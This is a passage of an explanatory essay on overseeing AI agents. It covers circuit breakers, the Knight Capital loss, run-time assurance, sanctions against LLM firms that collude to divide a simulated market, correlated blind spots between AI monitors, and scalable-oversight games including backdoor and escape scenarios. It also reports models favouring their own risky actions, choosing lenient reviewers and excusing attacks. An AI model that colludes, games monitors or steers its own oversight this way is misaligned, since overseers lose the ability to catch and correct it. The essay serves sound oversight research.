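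The software did not identify the cause of the fall. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices were rising. The pause worked using only a threshold and a timer, without information about anyone's intentions.

One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, had an interest in claiming so. But the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, an official panel of outside experts, agreed in its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the pause "worked effectively". It also doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall, because only computers can respond that quickly. It recommended that regulators and exchanges consider a longer second pause.

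Other halts that day did not help, and some made things worse. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares had programmed their own systems to pause after sharp price moves. When these firms paused, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The pause in futures stopped buyers and sellers together, but a firm that paused alone left a market that was still trading. An operator that halts an AI agent also has to consider the effect on systems that keep running, because they may depend on the agent's work.

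The rules for halting the whole stock market were not triggered during the crash. According to Duffy, they required a fall of 20% at that time of day, and the main index had fallen by just under 10%. After the crash, the exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. The advisory committee noted that a single mistaken trade had set off several of these pauses, so simple devices also raise false alarms.

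### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its software automatically. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the incident. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same signal that had once activated the old code, so incoming orders on 1 August started the old code on the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders because a change made after 2003 had separated it from the function that told it when an order was complete.

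The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the losses:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error in the old code. Trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
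- Another part of Knight's software recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.
- Senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop any orders.
- Technicians tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked correctly, which activated the old code there too.

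Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. The company already had most of the information it needed, but had not connected it to a switch that would stop the router. If the router had stopped automatically at the limit, staff could have looked for the fault that morning with no further losses. Stopping it would also have interrupted legitimate orders, but those delays would have cost Knight far less than the $460 million it lost.

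### Run-time assurance

Engineers use a stricter form of automatic halt to control robots, aircraft and other machines with software that is too complex to verify. They call this run-time assurance. In the best-known version, the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, there are four parts:

- a complex controller, which might be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time;
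- a simple backup controller can bring the machine to safety, for example by braking;
- a safe region contains all the conditions from which the backup can still prevent an accident;
- a checker gives control to the backup before the machine leaves the safe region.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres.

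The checker measures the distance ten times a second, so it must also allow for what the complex controller might do before the next measurement. If the robot can accelerate at no more than 1 metre per second squared, it could travel 0.41 metres and reach 4.1 metres per second in that tenth of a second. It would then need 4.2 metres to stop. The checker must therefore apply the brakes if the wall is less than about 4.61 metres away.

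This calculation is valid whatever the complex controller does, so engineers do not need to understand how the controller works. They only need to verify the checker, the brakes and the assumptions. If an assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, on a wet floor that halved the braking rate, the robot would need 8.4 metres to stop from 4.1 metres per second and would hit the wall.

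The trading pause is similar in structure. When price movements reach the edge of the acceptable range, trading stops temporarily as the backup. But it lacks the proof, because nobody can calculate how traders will react to a pause as precisely as engineers calculate a stopping distance.

An overseer can therefore be much simpler than the system it oversees if people can state safe limits in advance and the system has a safe state to return to. This supports the Etzionis' comparison of an AI guardian to a circuit breaker, at least for some tasks. An agent with a $100 prepaid card cannot spend $1,000, however clever it is, even if an AI overseer would have missed the purchase. An operator can similarly limit how many files an agent deletes or messages it sends.

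These limits have to apply to totals as well as to single actions. Knight had a check on the price of individual orders, but the harm came from the number of orders. Stopping an agent can also be unsafe. If it halts halfway through moving a database, the database may be unusable, so the operator needs a saved copy to restore.

Judging what a user meant still requires a person or an AI classifier. Fixed limits work well alongside classifiers because they cap the damage when a classifier makes a mistake. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands and use auto mode to screen the rest. Auto mode also has a simple limit of its own, which stops the agent after three blocks in a row, however the classifier would rate the next action.

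### What a penalty does to an AI system

Some harm comes from a pattern of actions that each look acceptable. If two companies' AI agents each leave half of a market to the other, no single decision about what to sell breaks a rule, so an overseer that approves actions one at a time has nothing to block. Competition authorities usually respond to such patterns with fines.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, set out when a penalty should deter a system that seeks profit:

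**Probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule**

As with false compliance reports, the less likely a penalty is, the larger it has to be to deter. This applies even to a system with no conscience, but it assumes that the system tries to maximise profit and takes the penalty into account. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how it is applied to the system. A fine, for example, gives a coding agent with no budget of its own no reason to change its behaviour.

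| Penalty | How it could change behaviour | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The system's task is to earn money, and its instructions or records show that the fine reduced its earnings | The system has no financial goal or never learns of the fine |
| Lower reputation | Customers or other systems stop giving it work | The operator restarts it under a new name |
| Suspension | The system cannot act, whatever its goals | The operator replaces it with another copy |
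| Penalty during training | Training makes the penalised behaviour less likely | The system learns to avoid detection instead |

Suspension is the most dependable of these because it works without any motive, and stopping the system can be enough to protect other people.

### A simulated market with automatic sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated market based on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total quantity rises. The models' task is to maximise profit. They cannot communicate, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes on their plans.

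In Lin and colleagues' version, the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The table compares ordinary competition, where each firm chooses its best response to the other, with a complete division of the market, where each firm makes only its cheaper product.

| | Competition | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
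| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round, while customers pay more and get less. Some specialisation is normal because each firm has a cheaper product, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues counted only specialisation and market concentration above the competitive level. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

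The experiment compared three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the models' instructions banned collusion and market division, but nothing enforced the ban. In the third, the "institutional" condition, the rules came with a published ladder of sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit with a minimum of $200, and finally temporary suspension from the market. A firm could return to good standing when its behaviour improved, and both firms received a notice each round about the rules and their status.

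With the profits in the table, a fine of 35% would cost a colluding firm 630. The expected fine exceeds the gain of 356 if the chance of being fined is at least 57%. At 75%, the fine would be 1,350, and a 27% chance would be enough.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
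|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The sanctions lowered the average grade for all six pairs of models. The written ban on collusion made little difference overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini models did worse under it, with an average grade of 3.60 compared with 2.93 without rules.

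The threat of sanctions alone did not prevent all violations. At least one sanction took effect in 81 of the 90 runs, and the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. In most runs, then, the sanctions corrected firms that had already triggered the detector.

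The overseer in this experiment was ordinary code, with no language model, that compared quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds. Two of its four signals were concentration and specialisation, the same measures that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to grade collusion. A firm that learned to keep those measures low would avoid fines and receive a good grade, even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. They report that total profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, which is consistent with weaker collusion, but the fines themselves may account for part of the difference.

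The comparison also does not show how much of the effect came from the fines. The firms that faced sanctions received updated notices in every round, while those under the written ban saw only a fixed text. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the sanctions after trial runs in the same kind of market, although they finalised them before the runs they reported. Real markets have more firms, ways to communicate and products that are harder to compare.

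### When the operator pays

In the simulation, a fine reduced the score the model was trying to maximise. In a real market, an AI system usually has no money, so its operator pays the fine. The operator can then change the system's instructions, replace the model or withdraw it.

Knight's router could not respond to a penalty, so any penalty had to work through the company. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. That requirement may have been more useful than the money, since the trading loss was already 38 times the fine. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after staff mistakenly used test data for live trading, and had fixed little beyond that fault.

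Fines on operators matter more when the operator profits from the harm. Knight already had a strong incentive to make its router work, but a company whose agents divide a market earns more as long as nobody notices.

A fine can deter such a company only if the authority can find out whose system was responsible. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list attribution and changing identities among the open problems in controlling collusion between AI agents, since an operator can start a new copy in seconds. Futures markets have dealt with a simpler form of this problem. Duffy told Congress that automated trading systems had to be identified and registered before using the exchange's platform, and that more than 10,000 had been by 2010. Registration lets the exchange trace an order to the firm behind it, which can pay a fine and repair the software.

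## When the overseer shares the faults of what it oversees

A company that worries about what its overseer misses can add a second one and stop any action that either of them flags. How much this helps depends on whether the two overseers miss the same violations.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each overseer misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the second overseer also misses one in ten of the violations that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same violations, the second overseer adds nothing, and 10% still get through. Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation r describes where: it is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If each overseer misses a share p of violations, then:

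**Share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)**

The p² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. The table uses a 10% miss rate for each overseer.

| Correlation of misses | Violations that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first overseer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

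At a correlation of 0.5, both overseers miss 5.5% of violations, more than five times as many as if they were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general version for overseers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

**Share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

Both formulas show that accuracy can matter more than difference. Halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers the share that both miss from 5.5% to about 3.3%. Halving both miss rates to 5% instead lowers it to 2.6%.

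A second overseer also adds false alarms. If each overseer wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions, independently of the other, 9.75% of acceptable actions get at least one flag. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 7.4%. A pair of similar overseers therefore interrupts people less than a pair of different ones, so a company that doesn't measure misses may think the similar pair is better.

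### Why language models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error that is common online can end up in all of them. They also use similar training methods. Some models derive from the same earlier model, because developers build new models from existing ones or train them on another model's output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using results from two public leaderboards. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

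| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since the leaderboard would mark two good models wrong when both gave the right answer.

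These percentages cannot stand in for r, because they describe only questions that both models had already got wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure that is closer to r. It builds on an older formula:

**Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

If two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, as in the first table. Goel and colleagues refined the formula by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probability each model gave to each answer.

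They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If the trend continues, overseers will share more blind spots with the systems they check as people rely on them more.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails together. No vote among these models could have got more than about 95% of the problems right. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be from 3% to 8%.

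A large panel can therefore contain much less independent judgement than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

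**Independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)**

For nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that differs from the majority of annotators is not always wrong. But human annotators were much more independent by the same measure, scoring 5.8.

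These studies tested how models answer questions, not how well they detect violations in agents' transcripts. The results make it likely that overseers from different developers miss many of the same violations, but a company still has to measure the overlap for its own overseers and the violations it cares about.

### Models that favour their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output. It is hard to measure because the model's output may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from quality.

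Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

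This favouritism can arise from shared errors alone. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, and the overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

An AI judge can favour its own answers even when the authors' names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. With no names shown, every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%.

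*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of this bias that matters directly for oversight. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, while in the other conditions it appeared as something the model had just written.

Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made them five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias.

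Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action. A developer can therefore easily avoid much of this bias by having the overseer judge each action in a new conversation. But this doesn't remove mistakes that come from training, and an overseer can side with a system without having written its actions, as the analysis agents did when they adopted the viewpoint of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

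Asking an overseer about its blind spots is no substitute for testing it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that if a system cannot tell two situations apart, it gives the same report about itself in both, however honest it is. Only an observer that can distinguish the situations can reveal what the system is missing.

### A weaker overseer for a stronger system

As an overseer, an older, weaker model may be cheaper to run and easier to trust than the newest one. Models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, so the weaker model's mistakes may also differ more from those of the system it oversees. But it makes more mistakes overall, and a stronger system may be able to deceive it.

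Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this disadvantage in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They expressed skill in Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning:

**Chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))**

The gap here is the overseen system's rating in the game minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the gap is 0, about 24% of the time at 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

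A model's general ability helps it more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how skill as a Guard or Houdini changes with a model's general rating, which they took from a public chatbot ranking. They expected skill to be flat at first, then rise with general ability and eventually level off. The table gives the estimated success rate when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

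| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

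The much better result for Debate partly reflects chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better at defeating oversight, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

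One response to a large gap is a chain of overseers, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, who have a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. The formula then gives these results:

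| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Using more, smaller steps helps at first, but each added step is another opportunity to fail. Engels and colleagues found that a single step appears best when a game favours the overseen system over an equally able overseer. Their success rates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps, so adding steps would not improve them.

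The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, but a deceptive model that passes the second step becomes the overseer for the third and may let similar models through. Catching a system in a game is also easier than making it trustworthy enough to oversee others. On the other hand, researchers instructed these models to deceive, so the results describe systems already trying to escape oversight, not how likely a system is to try.

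A stronger model can still improve by learning from a weaker one. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones that had specialised in the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. The gain was larger when the two models made different mistakes. But the stronger models had no incentive to mislead the weaker ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseeing a system that has one.

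### What economics says about collusion

An overseer and the system it oversees can make the same mistakes without cooperating. Economists have studied a separate problem, in which the overseer has a reason to stay silent. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, who is usually a human in their models.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 1990 that principals commonly have agents monitor one another, for example when authorities reward citizens for reporting crimes. This is attractive because colleagues and neighbours often know things the principal does not.

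Jean Tirole examined the danger of such arrangements in 1986. In his model, a supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something a worker wants to keep from the firm's owner. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it. If hiding it is worth €1,000 to the worker and the owner pays €600 for proof, both the worker and the supervisor gain if the worker secretly pays the supervisor €800. The owner can prevent the deal, at some cost, by raising the reward to €1,000 or by changing the worker's contract so that less depends on the proof.

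Only some of the conditions in these models hold for AI systems.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|
| The overseer has information that the principal lacks | Usually, because people read few of the transcripts |
| The overseer can hide what it finds | Often, because a deliberate miss looks like an honest one |
| The overseen system can offer something the overseer wants | Not money, but training may have given both a common goal, such as finishing the task |
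| The two can reach an agreement and keep it | If they can communicate, or if they are copies that can predict each other's choices |
| A higher reward makes the overseer report | Only if the reward is part of its training |

Bribery is the part of Tirole's model that applies least to AI. Kolt notes that AI agents do not care about money by default, and that designing them to care about it would create the conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent. An operator can also do things that an employer can't, such as cut off communication between the systems or erase the overseer's memory after each case.

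AI overseers may also be harder to intimidate. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an agent who can threaten to retaliate against the person who reports on them. An AI overseer has no job or family to threaten, but the people who act on its reports do.

A common goal is harder to rule out than a bribe, and the threat of monitoring may not overcome it. In experiments on market decisions, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling AI agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or reasoning reduced collusion only marginally. In one condition, an agent told that its reasoning was under observation colluded more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion either. Both papers study agents that compete in markets,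 and an overseer has a different task, so they are only indirect evidence about collusion between overseers and the systems they check.

Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor others "promising—though potentially perilous". The monitors could match the speed and scale of the systems they watch, but they are open to the same risks. If monitoring leads people to rely more on AI agents, a failure of the monitors could also do more damage. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents are due to a lack of competence, which incentives do not fix.

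The studies of shared errors support this judgement. But two systems with the same kinds of weakness do not always fail on the same cases, and an overseer that catches 45% of what another misses is still useful. Kolt also says that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them, which is true of an auditor that reads old transcripts but not of an overseer that can block an action.

### Who oversees the overseer

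If an AI overseer needs checking and another AI system does it, that system needs checking too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about this regress. Its title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards were no solution because nobody could trust them either. Plato was more optimistic and thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. There are at least four ways to end the regress.

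One option is to put a person at the end of the chain of overseers, as the Etzionis proposed for their AI guardians. That person can answer for the result and probably makes different mistakes than a model would. But people review large volumes badly, so they do more good by checking a random sample of the overseer's decisions than by approving every action.

Another is to end it with a check so simple that people can verify it completely. Such a check, like the one in run-time assurance, needs no oversight beyond someone confirming that its assumptions still hold. But it works only for limits that people can state in advance.

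Hurwicz proposed arranging the overseers in a circle, so that none goes unmonitored. B monitors A, C monitors how well B does it, and A monitors C. But each member then has some influence over its own monitor, which makes corrupt deals easier. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and can make deals with their neighbours. It concludes that no one guards the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

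AI overseers may not be selfish in the way Strulovici assumes, since developers can train them to report honestly. But three models with the same blind spot would approve one another's mistakes without making any deal.

The fourth solution is to plant violations and count how many the overseer reports. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract in which the principal sometimes secretly asks a worker to break a rule and pays the monitor for reporting it. Because the monitor cannot tell planted violations from real ones, it has a reason to look carefully every time. Paying an AI overseer would achieve nothing, but its developer can use the results to retrain or replace it.

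Planted cases can also show whether overseers tend to miss the same violations. Suppose two overseers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted violations. Their misses are independent if they share 10 of them, and have a correlation of 0.5 if they share 55. A test with only 100 planted violations would be much less informative, because even with a correlation of 0.5, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 2 to 10 shared misses.

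The method measures only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant. If an AI system writes the test cases, it may leave out the violations that the overseer cannot see. An overseer might also recognise a test. The results of Khullar and colleagues show that tests on stored examples can overstate how reliably a model will judge its own actions, because the bias is strongest for actions it has just produced. Tests should therefore reproduce the conditions in which the overseer will work.

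Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that finds some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. It puts a statement and its opposite to two models separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In their tests, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

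For AI systems, planted cases are the best of the four answers wherever a simple check is impossible, because they produce a miss rate that outsiders can examine. People still have to choose the cases, decide what rate is acceptable and act when the overseer exceeds it, but that is far less work than reviewing every decision.

### Making the second check different

The most obvious way to reduce shared misses, buying the overseer from a different developer, has weaker evidence behind it than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 openly available models from five families on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the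 verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the families differed. The general formula helps explain why. Suppose the first overseer misses 10% of violations, and the company can add a second from the same family that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses. Both would then miss the same violation in 4.2% of cases. An overseer from another family that missed 15%, with a correlation of 0.26, would do no better, because the figure would be 4.3%.

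An overseer from a different developer may still be worth paying for, because it reduces favouritism and protects against a fault that affects one company's models. The drawback is that a second supplier, possibly a competitor, must see transcripts that may contain users' private data or business secrets. A company should choose between candidate overseers by counting the planted cases that both the overseer and the system it oversees miss, rather than by developer.

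Giving the overseers different evidence looks more promising. Three models that read the same forged invoice may all approve the payment, however different they are. If one reads the invoice, another reads the company's own record of the supplier's bank account, and a third reads the supplier's portal, only one of them reads the forgery.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) divided twelve small models from four families among three sources of evidence. Every reliable way of getting a model to approve a fraudulent payment worked through a single source and affected only the models that read that source. One approval rule counted sources instead of votes, so a payment needed approval from models that had read at least two different sources. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% compared with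 7.4%).

The opposite error, refusing correct payments, was harder to limit because misleading text could cause it whichever source the models read. In the worst case, no approval rule based on these twelve models alone was both safe and usable. Adding a simple program that compared the payment details with the records solved this in Zanolini's tests, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program.

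Payments are easier to check because companies already keep several independent records of them. But when a coding agent wants to delete a branch, the user's message may be the only evidence of what the user wanted, and a second overseer can only read the same message. The company would have to gather more evidence, for instance by asking the user or checking whether anyone else still works on the branch. This takes time and may require access to more private data.

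Separate incentives address the risk that an overseer, or the company behind it, benefits from not reporting problems. At a minimum, the overseen system should not choose its own overseer. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose among an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer. Most switched between the AI monitor and the junior reviewer and rarely chose the stricter senior and lead reviewers. When models preferred the AI monitor to a human, they cited its efficiency, but their choices fit a preference for leniency better.

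A developer that sells both the agent and its overseer loses customers if the overseer interrupts too often, and it may suffer less when the overseer misses a problem and nobody notices. An outside overseer would not have this conflict if somebody other than the developer chose and paid it. But outsiders know the system less well, need access to confidential records and add to the cost. Outsiders paid for each violation they report also have a reason to exaggerate, much as auditors trained to find concerning behaviour learned to manufacture it.

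Reputation gives an outside overseer a limited reason to be careful. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023) presents a model in which a monitor's concern for its reputation has the most effect when that reputation is neither very good nor very bad. A supplier that everyone already trusts might therefore put less effort into checking. A client can counter this by continuing to plant violations after years of good results, and by paying the supplier for accuracy on those cases, with a deduction for false alarms.

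## Which governance decisions may be delegated and who answers for them

Planted violations can show how many cases an AI overseer misses, but people still have to choose which decisions it should make. Legislatures face a similar problem with government agencies. The US Environmental Protection Agency knows more about pollution than Congress, whose laws it enforces, or the judges who review its rules. But its officials may pursue aims that Congress did not intend, for example if an industry gains influence over them. Administrative law lets agencies use their expertise while holding them to their purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) proposes borrowing from administrative law for AI systems that help govern AI.

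### The doctrines and their use for AI

Congress may delegate a power only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928, when it upheld a law in which Congress told the president to equalise production costs at home and abroad and left him to work out the tariffs that would do so. For an AI overseer, "keep our agents safe" is too vague to be such a principle. "Block commands that destroy data the user cannot restore" leaves room for judgement but makes the purpose of that judgement clear to a reviewer. US courts apply the test leniently, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws under it only twice, both times in 1935, so a company that wants real limits would have to apply it more strictly.

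Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs explicit permission for decisions of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Caputo suggests that people might similarly reserve some AI decisions for themselves, or delegate them only with substantial human instruction and oversight. His examples are critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. An AI overseer should not treat a general instruction to prevent harm as permission to shut down a hospital's computers. It also should not decide the limits of its own authority. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, partly for a similar reason.

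Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and ignore better ones its lawyers think of later. In 1943 the Supreme Court sent an order back to the US securities regulator because the stated reasons did not support it. The regulator issued the same order again with different reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. Rules could likewise require an AI overseer to record its reason before a decision takes effect, and require reviewers to judge the decision on that record. But the 1947 ruling shows that a decision-maker set on a result can reach it again by giving better reasons.

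Judges who lack the expertise to say whether an agency's decision was right can use "hard look" review, which checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and the obvious alternatives. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had doubts about the belts but had not considered requiring airbags alone. A reviewer could check an AI auditor in the same way. When METR's analysis agent excused an attack because of "approval from the board", a reviewer needed no technical knowledge to ask who was on the board.

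Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider comments from the people affected and respond to them. Government agencies usually have a similar duty. Before making a rule, they must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule for smoked fish because the agency had not disclosed the research it relied on or answered the objection that the required heating would make whitefish unsaleable. Fish smokers knew something the agency did not, and Caputo expects people affected by AI governance to have similar local knowledge.

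### Three decisions that AI might take over

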